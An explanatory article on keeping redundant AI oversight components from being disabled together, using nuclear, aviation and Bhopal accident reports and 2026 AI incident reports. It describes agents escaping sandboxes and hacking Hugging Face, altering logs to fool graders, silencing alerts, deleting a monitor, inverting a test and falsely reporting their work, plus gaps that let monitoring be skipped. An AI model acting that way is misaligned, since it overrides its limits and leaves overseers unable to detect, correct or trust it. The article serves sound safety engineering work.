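# Preventing redundant AI oversight and monitoring components from being disabled at the same time

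## What it means to lose several safeguards at once

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, for example by running code, changing files or sending requests to other computers. Agents misread instructions, make mistakes and sometimes do things nobody asked for, so the companies that run them add oversight components. An oversight component is any software or person that observes, blocks, records or reports what an AI system does. Companies commonly use several, expecting that if one misses a problem, another will catch it.

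Redundancy fails if the components are disabled together, which can happen in ordinary ways. One administrator's password may give access to every component's settings. Or an engineer may switch off one component for a repair, unaware that a colleague switched off the redundant one the week before. Nuclear plants and other hazardous industries have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI companies.

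### The components around an agent

The action classifier is the safeguard closest to the agent. It checks a command before it runs and blocks it if it looks dangerous. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier that the AI company Anthropic built for its coding agent, Claude Code. This classifier is a separate language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot argue the classifier into a bad decision. File reads go ahead without this check, as do edits inside the project folder. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user what to do, or ends the process if no user is available. Ending the process is an example of failing closed, which means stopping the supervised activity when its oversight is missing.

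Many current models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they act. A reasoning monitor reads these steps. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Misalignment monitoring* describes a monitor that reviews reasoning and actions asynchronously, so the model doesn't wait for the monitor before each step. The monitor can stop a conversation, but OpenAI warns that it can miss things and tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

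OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own research runs. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (every word fragment it produces) and pass suspicious cases to slower, more expensive automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the case looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Monitoring on this scale uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, which gives anyone short of capacity a reason to reduce it.

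Logs record what the agent did. They do not stop anything by themselves, but alert rules and human investigators both depend on them.

Sandboxes and network restrictions limit what an agent can do, whereas oversight components supervise what it does, a distinction Anthropic draws in a separate engineering post. When all the oversight components are down, a sandbox may or may not still contain the agent, and the company has no good way to tell.

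### A coding agent with three components

A software company might let a coding agent work overnight with access to its code and cloud account. Three components monitor the agent. An action classifier checks commands before they run. A reasoning monitor reads the agent's chain of thought a few minutes later and pages the engineer on call if something is wrong. A log alert applies fixed rules to the record of commands and network traffic, and pages the same engineer if, for example, a secret key appears on a machine where it doesn't belong.

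The agent cannot log in to a test server, so it searches the system for another key and uses one that belongs to the billing department. The classifier should block the search. If it doesn't, the agent's reasoning may well include a remark that this other key should work too, which the monitor can detect. If the reasoning contains no such remark, the log alert fires when the billing key appears on the test server. The three components are redundant for this failure because each is meant to catch it if the others don't.

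The three components are not redundant for every failure. For example, if the agent cannot get its code to pass a test, it might quietly weaken the test. A classifier built like Anthropic's never receives that change because it is an edit inside the project folder, and the log rules look for keys. Only the reasoning monitor could catch it. If that monitor is off, the company has no protection against weakened tests, even though the other two components are working.

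Joint loss means that all the components guarding against the same failure are out at the same time. A count of running components is of little use unless somebody has recorded which failures each one covers. Anthropic notes, in a related point about its classifier, that a model whose reasoning hides its bad intentions can still trigger a rule with its action, while a model whose actions look harmless can reveal its intentions in its reasoning.

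The safeguards also act at different times. A classifier prevents the action, whereas an asynchronous monitor and a log alert report it afterwards. On OpenAI's timings, up to an hour may pass between a concern surfacing and the pause. That is soon enough to revoke a stolen key, but too late to save a database the agent has already deleted.

### Missing something and being out

A component can be in full working order and still let things through. Anthropic says that any probabilistic defence has a miss rate above zero. In the company's test on a small sample of 52 real cases of its agent overstepping, its classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission.

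Human reviewers also miss dangerous actions, often more than automated classifiers do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one plainly dangerous command among routine approval requests. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell as their attention faded, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and the testers might have cared more if they had been working on their own code. Even so, a person who clicks "approve" all afternoon is a weak backup, though one who still stops some dangerous commands, which a disabled safeguard cannot do.

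A component is disabled when it does not do its job because someone or something switched it off, removed it, cut off its output or never started it. A disabled component misses everything, but its last test score does not reflect this, and it produces no alerts, just like a working monitor when there is nothing to report. A company reduces a working classifier's misses by improving it, but reduces disablement by controlling who can turn the classifier off and making sure somebody notices when it is off.

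In the running example, disablement can take four forms:

- Someone switches the component off. An engineer sets the classifier to "off" in the settings file, and anyone who opens the file can read it there.
- Nobody ever starts it. The company launches a second copy of the agent for a rush job and attaches no reasoning monitor. No switch stands at "off", so the gap only comes to light if someone compares the list of running agents with the list of running monitors.
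- It runs, but its alerts go nowhere. Someone empties the list of people whom the log alert pages. A health check that tests only whether the program is running will pass.
- A rewrite of the code leaves it out. The reasoning monitor was part of the program that launches the agent, and the new version of that program does not include it.

*OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed cases of the last three forms in October 2026. A safeguard can also go unstarted without anyone making a mistake. Before OpenAI expanded its monitoring in the summer of 2026, it concentrated on the runs it considered riskiest, and some other training and inference runs with tools went unmonitored.

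### Four routes to joint loss

A second or third component adds protection only to the extent that it keeps working when the first one fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate this with ten safety techniques, each of which fails one time in ten. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if the failures always coincide, in which case nine of the techniques add nothing. The paper discusses ways of training models, but the same arithmetic applies to monitors that somebody switches off.

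Reliability engineers call the loss of two or more components through one shared cause a common-cause failure. Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, notes that the potential for such failures makes redundancy less effective. The nuclear industry has the longest records of them. Its plants keep two or more complete, redundant sets of equipment, called trains, for the same safety function, and regulators from several countries pool reports of shared failures. In *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, Chatri, Azhar and colleagues (2026) class a common-cause failure as complete when every redundant component fails at once. They count 173 complete failures among 2,197 recorded events, and report that the main causes were human actions in design or operation, ahead of manufacturing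 faults.

The first way the coding agent could lose all three safeguards at once is through a shared dependency. All three receive their copy of the agent's activity from one data feed. If an update changes the feed's format, none of them can process it. The agent's commands then run unchecked, unless the classifier is designed to block commands when it fails. The company can guard against this by separating the dependencies, for instance by giving the log alert its own feed.

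A shared authority is more dangerous because it can disable all three components without anything failing first. One settings file holds their switches, and one administrator's credential opens it. A single edit can turn everything off, whether made by an engineer, a thief with the credential, or the agent if someone lent it the credential for a deployment. Real products have such switches for good reasons. Anthropic explains that one administrator setting in Claude Code turns auto mode off for a whole organisation. Under Anthropic's default rules, the classifier should block the agent from disabling logs or changing its own permissions, but that protection works only while the classifier is running. Permission control addresses this risk, particularly separation of duty, which splits a sensitive operation so that no single identity can complete it.

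Tests and migrations can also disable several safeguards at once. Suppose the company moves the agent to new servers, and one engineer reinstalls all three components from a checklist that lacks the step for starting them. All three then stay off. Chatri and colleagues describe the same pattern in nuclear plants, where one procedure applies to every component in a redundant group and the same staff often carry it out, so an error reaches all of them. They suggest that using different people for testing and maintenance can be an effective defence. For the migration, this means staggering the work so that two components are never in transition at once, and having a second person verify it independently. That person should work from evidence and not from the engineer's conclusion, for example by sending a harmless test command that the classifier ought to block instead of reading the ticked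 checklist.

The remaining way to lose several safeguards at once is to turn one off without knowing that its partners are already down. Suppose the log alert has reached nobody since a paging account expired in the spring. On Tuesday an engineer turns off the classifier because it has been blocking legitimate commands, and forgets to turn it back on. On Thursday a colleague stops the reasoning monitor for an hour's repair, confident that the other two safeguards are working. The three losses have unrelated causes, so they don't meet the definition of a common-cause failure. They also don't count toward the beta factor, which is the fraction of a component's failures that also disable its redundant partners, because none of the three losses caused the others.

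A shared status display would have given the colleague on Thursday the information they lacked, by showing which oversight components were working, degraded or bypassed at that moment. Bypassing a component means deliberately disabling it, usually temporarily, for a test, repair or other task. A bypass lock goes further than a display and blocks a new bypass while a redundant partner is already out of service.

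### Deliberate, careless and authorised disablement

The engineer who forgot about the classifier disabled a safeguard through carelessness, while a thief with the administrator's credential would do so deliberately, as would an agent that turned off its monitor to pursue its own goal. But safeguards are also often disabled with permission. In July 2026, OpenAI evaluated its models' hacking abilities without the classifiers that normally block such activity, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. It relied on an isolated environment to contain them, but the models escaped and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Bypasses are also routine. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips permission checks.

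A bypass lock blocks a second bypass whether the person requesting it is careless, malicious or busy, so nobody has to establish a motive first or build a separate defence for each. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to AI agents. It says an agent might do something dangerous because it is overeager, makes an honest mistake, is hijacked by instructions planted in a file or web page, or has goals of its own, and its answer in all four cases is to block the action.

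The same measure will not work equally well against everyone, though. A careless engineer will not try to get around a status display, but an intruder may feed it false readings. Separation of duty stops someone who holds only one credential, so an intruder who has stolen two can get past it.

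## Accident and event reports from hazardous industries

American nuclear plants must report to their regulator any event in which one cause disables two independent trains of a safety system. The reports often give times to the minute and record what each person believed while the safeguards were disabled. Two other cases, from an airliner and a chemical plant, had very different outcomes.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

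At Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, each reactor's heat boiled a separate supply of water, called feedwater, in steam generators. If the feedwater stopped, the reactor lost its normal means of cooling. Unit 2 therefore had three emergency feedwater pumps, which started automatically, and two lines to carry their water. Each line had a valve that could block it.

The main pumps at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant stopped just after four in the morning on 28 March 1979. All three emergency pumps started, but no water reached the steam generators because both valves between the pumps and the generators were closed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days later, lists the closed valves first among six potential failures behind the reactor core damage.

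Investigators never established why both emergency feedwater valves were closed during the accident. Staff had closed them on 26 March for a routine test of the emergency pumps, the only permitted reason for closing them. Maintenance staff may have forgotten to reopen them, as the usual account says. But investigators thought it equally possible that someone closed them again by mistake after the test, from a control point elsewhere in the plant, or that the operators closed them in the first moments of the accident. If the usual account is right, the reactor ran for about two days with no usable emergency feedwater.

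Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator saw that the emergency pumps were running but missed the two lights showing that the valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why he missed the other. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission, which investigated the accident, that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. The commission also found that crews did not systematically check the plant's status or its valves when shifts changed. So if the valves had been closed since the 26th, several crews had come on duty without finding out.

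Eight minutes into the accident, someone realised that the steam generators were getting no water, though witnesses disagreed about who. The operator Craig Faust checked the valve indicator lights, found the two closed valves and opened them. By then the steam generators had been dry for about six minutes.

Investigators judged that those eight minutes added to the operators' confusion but had no significant effect on the outcome, so Three Mile Island is a clear case of joint loss but a poor example of such a loss causing a disaster. The serious damage came from a relief valve that stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes and let the reactor's own cooling water escape, while the operators cut back the emergency supply because they thought the system had too much water. An indicator light again misled them. It showed that the power holding the valve open had gone off, which they took to mean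 that the valve had shut.

### Three Mile Island Unit 1, 1993

On the night of 29 January 1993, the undamaged reactor next door lost two redundant cooling trains while running at full power, according to an inspection report by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1993). Each train used river water to cool a closed loop, which in turn cooled the equipment that removes leftover heat from the reactor after a shutdown, as well as the motors and bearings of several emergency pumps. The trains were independent, and either could do the whole job alone.

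Once a week, staff ran the river pumps of both trains for at least an hour to keep silt from building up. At 1 a.m. an auxiliary operator, who worked the equipment out in the plant, reached a step in the procedure for bypassing the coolers "if necessary" to soften a change in temperature. He bypassed them on both trains. The step was left over from the long shutdown after the 1979 accident, when the plant had a temporary cooling arrangement. Three senior managers had approved the procedure with the outdated step still in it less than a year before.

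The auxiliary operator told the control room that he had repositioned the valves for the weekly procedure, and a control room operator acknowledged the message without realising that both heat exchangers were now cut off. The foreman had put the procedure in the auxiliary operator's pile of tasks, so the auxiliary operator assumed that it contained something for him to do. He thought the arrangement was safe because the river water still had a complete flow path. He later told the inspector that he would not have known to reopen the valves in an emergency.

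A second control room operator found the problem because he had read the night's procedures and wanted to know when the pumps would run. He asked a different auxiliary operator, who had never heard of the task, and then found the half-finished paperwork on the shift supervisor's desk. At 3:30 he saw that nobody had marked the bypass step as not applicable. The valves were back in position at 3:55, after 2 hours and 55 minutes out of position.

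No emergency occurred in that time, so the event caused no damage. The plant's operating rules gave staff one hour to begin shutting the reactor down if both trains were out, but staff couldn't follow this rule because they didn't know that both were out. The inspector asked the company to work out what would have happened if a large cooling pipe had broken during those three hours, and left the issue open. According to *Chronology of Problems TMI-1*, a list kept by a local advocacy group, the regulator issued a notice of violation.

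Eight minutes after fixing the valves, the same crew had trouble with another system. A pressure switch that helps start one train of emergency spray pumps failed a test, and the crew needed to bypass it with a jumper wire. Three of them studied the wiring diagram and picked the wrong contact. The operations director and a plant engineer later approved their choice, but all five had relied on the same diagram. The crew used a control room light to confirm the work, but their wire had bypassed only the light's circuit, not the pump circuit. A technician who had come to replace the switch questioned the job, and the plant confirmed at 8:10 that he was right. The mistake affected only one train, which could probably still have started.

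### Eastern Air Lines Flight 855, 1983

An airliner with three engines can keep flying after one stops, and the engines have separate oil systems so that a leak in one does not affect the others. On 5 May 1983, Eastern Air Lines Flight 855, a Lockheed L-1011 flying from Miami to Nassau, lost oil from all three engines.

Mechanics had replaced the chip detector in each engine during the night. A chip detector sits in the oil system and collects metal particles, which are an early sign of wear. It needs rubber seals, but the mechanics were used to getting detectors with the seals already in place, and they installed all three without them. A brief turn of the engines afterwards showed no leak, because it takes longer than that for enough oil to escape to be noticed.

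The crew shut down the first engine when its oil pressure dropped, and turned back towards Miami. Then the oil pressure readings for the other two engines fell. The crew suspected the gauges, because three engines losing oil at the same time seemed nearly impossible, as it would have been if the failures had been independent. Both remaining engines stopped, and the aircraft glided down over the sea until the crew restarted the first one. They landed on that engine alone. The engines were damaged, but nobody was hurt.

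The airline had already had in-flight engine shutdowns caused by badly fitted chip detectors. On those flights the mistake affected only one engine, and the aircraft landed safely on the others. Because redundancy kept the consequences small, the airline could more easily keep working the same way.

### One relay for two pumps

Redundant components sometimes fail together because of a flaw built into the equipment, without anyone making a mistake at the time. In Information Notice 87-34, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1987) described a case at Indian Point Unit 2, in New York State. The plant had two motor-driven auxiliary feedwater pumps, the same kind of backup that failed at Three Mile Island. Both should have started if either the water in the steam generators ran low or the main feedwater was lost.

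The designers also wanted to prevent the pumps from starting too early in one kind of emergency, when other large equipment has to start in sequence. They added inhibit relays, which hold back the start signal until the pumps' turn comes. But they routed the ordinary start signals for both pumps through the contacts of these relays. If either relay's contacts stuck open, both signals would be blocked and neither pump would start automatically.

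The relays never failed in this way. The company found the flaw on 30 April 1987, during a review begun after several unrelated operating problems, and gave each pump its own relay within the 72 hours its licence allowed. Engineers then checked the neighbouring Unit 3 and found that one relay could stop both pumps there too, although the circuit had a different design.

The notice also describes a flaw that the Salem plant in New Jersey reported in 1985. Salem's engineers had worried that a tornado might damage the tank that supplied its three auxiliary feedwater pumps, causing the pumps to run dry and break, so they added a circuit to switch the pumps off if the water ran out. A fault in a single test switch, pressure instrument or relay in that circuit could have switched off all three pumps while the tank was full.

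Both flaws came from protective features that engineers had added. Testing each pump on its own might never have exposed them, because each pump worked. Somebody found the flaws by tracing the circuits and asking what the pumps had in common.

### The alarm panel at Salem, 1992

In an event closer to the loss of a monitoring system, Salem Unit 2 lost the panel of alarm tiles above its controls on 13 December 1992. The tiles lit up when something in the plant went wrong. They stood for separate alarms, but a newly installed computer system with 35 microprocessors drove all of them, so they shared one path to the operators. The control room also had a printer that typed out changes in alarm status.

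The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Improper Integration of Software into Operating Practices* (1993) explains how the panel went out. An operator at a workstation was trying to get data on the system's status, but a switch was in the wrong position, so whatever he typed went to a high-priority channel of the computer that recorded alarms. He mistyped, and the characters happened to form a valid command that required further input. The computer waited for that input, which never arrived, and stopped updating everything else, including the panel.

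The alarm tiles did not change, so to the operators it looked like a quiet shift at full power. After 90 minutes, the printer recorded a change in an alarm, somebody noticed that the matching tile had not responded, and staff restarted the computer. This was not a complete joint loss, because the printer had kept working. Without it, the operators would have had to wait for some other discrepancy to reveal the failure.

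An inspection team from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1993) found that the system gave no sign that it had failed and that nobody had trained the operators to check it routinely. The company had done little review of the software before installing it. The event had no safety consequences, and in a later simulator session operators handled several emergencies well without the panel. But the team warned that an undetected loss could delay their response or lead them to make errors.

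The team also found that conditions at the plant had met the criteria for declaring an alert, an official emergency level. The operators did not declare one because they had been trained to count the loss from when they discovered it, and they repaired the panel almost immediately after that. An emergency rule that counts from discovery cannot trigger a response while the loss is hidden.

The loss of control room alarms at Salem was the third that year to draw attention at the highest level of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. At 1 a.m. on 17 October, every alarm in the main control room of the Callaway plant in Missouri had been out without the operators knowing. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, engineers discovered this two days later when they reviewed the recorded data.

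### Backups that were already out

The fourth way to lose redundant safeguards together begins when one fails unnoticed while the others still work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Undetected Unavailability of the Turbine-Driven Auxiliary Feedwater Train* (1984) describes five such cases from 1982 and 1983. In each, a steam-driven emergency pump could not have started because its steam valve had been left tripped. The consequences were small because the electric pumps remained available in all five cases.

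In four of the five cases, the control room had no indicator for the fault or had a faulty one. At Ginna, in New York State, a contractor had probably knocked a lever while working nearby, and the switch that should have triggered the indicator never made contact. One of Salem's pumps had apparently been out for eight days when it failed to start when actually needed. In the fifth case, at Salem's other unit, the indicator worked, and an operator noticed it about an hour after the test that had caused the problem. Five cases are too few to prove much about indicators, but the difference is large.

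A backup's failure can go unnoticed for longer when software causes it. At Indian Point Unit 3, a supplier's technician loaded the wrong version of a program into a system that starts the auxiliary feedwater pumps when the usual protection has failed, and nobody tested the result properly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that the error lasted from July 1992 until a routine test on 31 December. Anyone who took the main system out of service during those months would have been relying, without knowing it, on a backup that might not have worked.

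At Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, several safeguards were not operating when an accident began. The plant stored methyl isocyanate, a highly poisonous liquid. It had a refrigeration unit to keep the liquid cold and slow any reaction, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas, and a flare to burn what the scrubber let through. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into one of the tanks and set off a violent reaction. The plant had shut down the refrigeration months before, the scrubber was on standby, and workers had removed a length of the pipe to the flare.

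People inside the plant knew about all of this. Each outage had its own explanation, and the plant kept storing the chemical with all three safeguards out of service. The gas killed thousands of people in the surrounding city. Engineers have long disagreed about whether the scrubber and the flare could have handled so much gas even in working order. The outages therefore cannot account for the whole death toll, but they left workers with almost nothing to try when the gas escaped.

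### How the cases divide

| Case | Route to joint loss | How long it went unnoticed | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island Unit 2, 1979 | Never established (possibly a test) | 8 minutes of the accident, perhaps two days before it | Steam generators without water |
| Three Mile Island Unit 1, 1993 | Test procedure | 2½ hours | A colleague's question about the schedule |
| Flight 855, 1983 | Maintenance | From the night's work until the flight | Falling oil pressure |
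| Indian Point Unit 2, 1987 | Shared dependency (no actual loss) | From the design until 1987 | A design review |
| Salem Unit 2, 1992 | Shared dependency | 90 minutes | A printer that disagreed with the panel |
| Bhopal, 1984 | New outages while partners were already out | Staff knew of the outages | No discovery needed |

Some cases fit more than one row of this scheme. The 1993 event could happen only because the procedure was bad and one person could reach and operate the valves of both trains without a second person's agreement. Bhopal differs from the rest because better information alone would not have helped much. Somebody also had to be able to refuse the next outage or stop the plant.

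Shared authority plays a part in several cases, but none is a proven case of someone using it to disable safeguards on purpose. The closest is Salem, where operators had tried to use password-protected software against the station's rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's team could not establish who had typed the command or whether that person meant to. Most of these industries' reports concern tired, misinformed or overconfident people, but someone with a stolen administrator credential, or an AI agent trying to avoid its monitor, would deliberately look for shared components like the relay that engineers at Indian Point overlooked for years.

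### What case reports cannot show

Nobody can calculate from these reports how often redundant safeguards are out of service at the same time, because the reports cover only events that somebody noticed, and several of the discoveries depended on luck. If the control room operator in 1993 had not asked about the pumps, the auxiliary operator would probably have restored the valves at the end of the procedure, and the only trace might have been a ticked form. The count by Chatri and colleagues has the same limitation, since it gives a share of recorded failures and not a rate per year or per test.

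The 1993 report gives a rough idea of how often staff bypassed both trains during the weekly procedure. The inspector reviewed earlier runs as far back as 1986 and found no other case. If he saw every run, it happened once in more than 300 runs. This estimate is weak because it rests on a single event, and it applies only to one badly written procedure at one plant.

Successes are even harder to count, because no one has to report it when an engineer checks the other train, finds it out of service and postpones a repair. The five steam-driven pumps are a partial exception, since the regulator recorded that redundancy had worked there. The same notice lists eight remedies that plants had adopted, including better indicators, daily visual checks, training and a warning sign by the lever. It gives no figures on whether any of them reduced the number of pumps left out of service.

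## Incident reports from AI companies

Unlike American nuclear plants, AI companies mostly choose which incidents to report. In September 2026 Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far did not cover the agent incidents OpenAI had been disclosing. OpenAI was writing a voluntary framework for such disclosures at the time. Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's incidents of July and October 2026 therefore comes from the company itself, which also tested what might have prevented them.

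### A test with most of its oversight missing

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must find and exploit a software flaw. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, and the other was a research model it never meant to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the hacking classifiers and several other safeguards were missing, and the wish to measure the models' full ability explains only some of the gaps.

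| Safeguard | During the evaluation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block dangerous hacking | Off | They would have interfered with the measurement |
| Automatic reviewer, a model that checks an agent's riskier commands before they run | Absent | OpenAI had not extended its product safeguards to all internal tests |
| Production system prompt, the standing instructions that tell a model to stay within bounds | Absent | OpenAI tests research models with simpler, generic instructions |
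| Reasoning monitors | Never started | OpenAI had concentrated them on coding agents and many of its training runs |
| Security monitoring of networks and accounts | On | |

The classifiers had to be off because the agents' assignment was to break into software, and OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that the classifiers would have flagged this work as unsafe. A reasoning monitor, however, can read and raise alerts without blocking anything, so it could have run without changing the scores. OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors on every evaluation that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It still describes its hacking tests as running without blocking classifiers.

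OpenAI found that the models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to fool the automatic graders, but none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. It also found little evidence that the models were trying to deceive human reviewers. The logs still held the evidence, but no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning at the time.

### Three weeks of alerts

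The security monitoring worked, and staff had several chances to notice what the agents were doing. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a shared software server as a message board and some agents reaching the internet when they should not have. The leaders who later handled incident response did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. On 27 June the security tool raised an alert about systematic probing of the internal network. Responders traced the probing to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that it did not need to be stopped.

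On 5 July, after the agents' heavy traffic had brought down the software server, another alert led responders to an unauthorised administrator account. They took the server offline and rebuilt it, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. The investigation that linked the break-in to OpenAI's own agents began only after an alert about unusual account activity on 19 July. Investigators found the link the next day, 22 days after staff had let the June run continue.

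The June alert reached people who could have stopped the run, and they correctly identified where the alert came from. OpenAI does not explain why they let the run continue. One plausible reason is that they knew it was a hacking test, in which they would expect agents to probe a network. If so, letting the agents hack also weakened the security alerts, because it gave every alert an innocent explanation. A monitor that read the agents' reasoning would have had better evidence. During the July break-in, for example, one agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on.

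Stopping the June run might not have prevented the break-in. An administrator account that should not have existed gave staff much stronger evidence on 5 July, but the tests were running again two days later. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

### What the missing safeguards might have done

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI reports that this rate can drop more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's system prompt and harness (the software that connects a model to its instructions and tools). Elsewhere in the technical report, OpenAI attributes a drop of the same size to the harness of Codex, its coding agent, and calls the experiments preliminary.

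"Can drop" may describe the best result rather than the average, and OpenAI gives no starting rate. If half of all attempts originally ended in a compromise, a hundredfold reduction would still leave four or five compromises in one pass through the 898 tasks. In July the agents shared what they found, so one success could help many others. A system prompt is also not an oversight component, because it instructs the model to stay within bounds but can't detect when the model exceeds them.

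The result for the automatic reviewer is more relevant, because the reviewer checks commands before they run. OpenAI tried it on recordings of agents involved in the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recording. OpenAI doesn't say how many recordings it used or how many acceptable actions the reviewer would have flagged. The number of false alarms matters a lot in a hacking test, because so much of the permitted work looks dangerous.

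OpenAI's third claim is about its reasoning monitors. In August it said that the system it had deployed by then would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. On 29 October it published a more detailed claim based on a replay of the recorded activity. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in that replay the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach. But according to OpenAI's own timeline, agents reached the internet early on 8 July, about three days before the first theft of data from Hugging Face's servers, so OpenAI seems to be counting from a later escape.

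A more serious weakness of the replay is that OpenAI may have tested its monitor on the case it had studied most closely. When OpenAI searched its past runs for similar misbehaviour, it used what it had learned from the incident to make the monitor better at recognising that behaviour, and the monitor in the replay may have had the same improvements. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, notes that nobody has published an independent validation. A page also helps only if the person who receives it stops the run, and in June the staff on call decided not to.

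A real incident from September is better evidence, though it is only one case. A model in an OpenAI training run reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it strengthened the containment.

Other tests in 2026 also went wrong partly because of how people had set them up. GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions in a test by the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI reports that the institute had not explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* notes that Anthropic has also disclosed that its agents entered outside systems without authorisation, during misconfigured tests.

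### The agent that silenced the alerts

On 20 October OpenAI disclosed two cases in which coding agents inside the company disabled oversight components. Neither case led to a break-in at another company, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*.

The first case began on 3 October, when a researcher asked an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol to turn feedback from employees on Slack into evaluation tasks. To prevent a leak, the researcher told it not to send any messages. The software the agent was working on had its own misalignment monitor. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) reports that this monitor could not save the reasons for its findings to a database and that processing then stopped, which means the system failed closed. The researcher told the agent to make an ordinary repair by saving the findings somewhere else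 and trying again.

The agent passed the repair to a subagent, a second agent that it directed. Both agents initially treated safety alerts as exempt from the ban on messages, and the subagent warned against silencing them. The parent agent then reversed its position and ordered the alerts turned off. According to SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring*, the researcher had given the instruction 82 messages earlier.

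The subagent emptied the lists of people who received alerts. Help Net Security reports that it also changed the software so that no result could be saved unless the alerts were suppressed. The software had previously stopped because its monitor could not record its findings. After the change, it would stop if the monitor could alert anyone. The subagent was right to object, but it took orders from the agent it was objecting to.

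The monitor kept running and saving its findings, which anyone could still have read, but it did not alert anyone to them. The agent told the researcher that no messages had been sent, which was true but gave no hint that the alerts were off.

### The agent that removed a monitor

On 6 October a user asked an agent running GPT-6 Astra to copy part of a reference program into the user's program while leaving the existing tools alone. That part handled requests to a model. The user's program had a monitor, but the reference program did not. Another agent had already told Astra never to disable the monitor, even temporarily.

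When Astra handed the job to a subagent, it loosened this to keeping the monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code. Both agents then took the phrase as permission to remove the monitoring. At Three Mile Island in 1993, an auxiliary operator similarly took the words "if necessary" in a procedure as permission to bypass both trains. Both phrases left the reader to judge whether a safeguard could be removed or bypassed, with no criteria for deciding.

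The subagent deleted the monitor's settings and its connections to the rest of the program. It also replaced an automated test that checked whether the monitor was present with one that passed only if the monitor was absent.

Astra recognised that the new code would have no monitoring and, according to Mynavi News, judged this favourably. It reported the work as finished without mentioning the monitor. When the user asked whether it had removed it, Astra replied that it had not removed the running monitor. OpenAI calls this answer false. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* quotes a post in which Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, says that Astra "lied".

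OpenAI detected both cases on the day they happened. The monitor on the coding agents themselves is one component that could have caught them. SMARTmania reports that this monitor runs in the service that handles requests to the model, where the agents cannot reach it. An agent can delete the monitor of a program it is editing, but it would find it much harder to remove its own. However, nothing stopped either agent automatically, and OpenAI did not rate either case P0, its highest severity rating and the only one that pages the security team immediately.

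### Gaps in the monitoring of coding agents

OpenAI had also seen several cases in which an agent that was itself monitored launched a new deployment with monitoring switched off. SMARTmania reports that this is easier with evaluations, because OpenAI does not require monitoring for weaker models such as GPT-6 Luna. The exemption makes sense, since monitoring uses a lot of computing power and a weak model can do less damage. But the software for launching evaluations presumably has to accept runs without a monitor, and an agent might use that option for a model that isn't exempt. OpenAI is working on a rule that would automatically end any workload without an approved case for how it is monitored.

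Monitoring of the coding agents had gaps of its own. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, spent three weeks from 21 July looking for weaknesses in it, and published a summary on 22 October. Diario TI describes three of the findings:

- About 10% of the coding traffic that the monitor should have covered between May and July may have gone unreviewed. The system did not review the points at which an agent condenses its earlier work to make room for more.
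- The monitor ran only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent that kept working could postpone its review indefinitely.
- Two settings that the sender of a request controlled could turn off monitoring for new agents.

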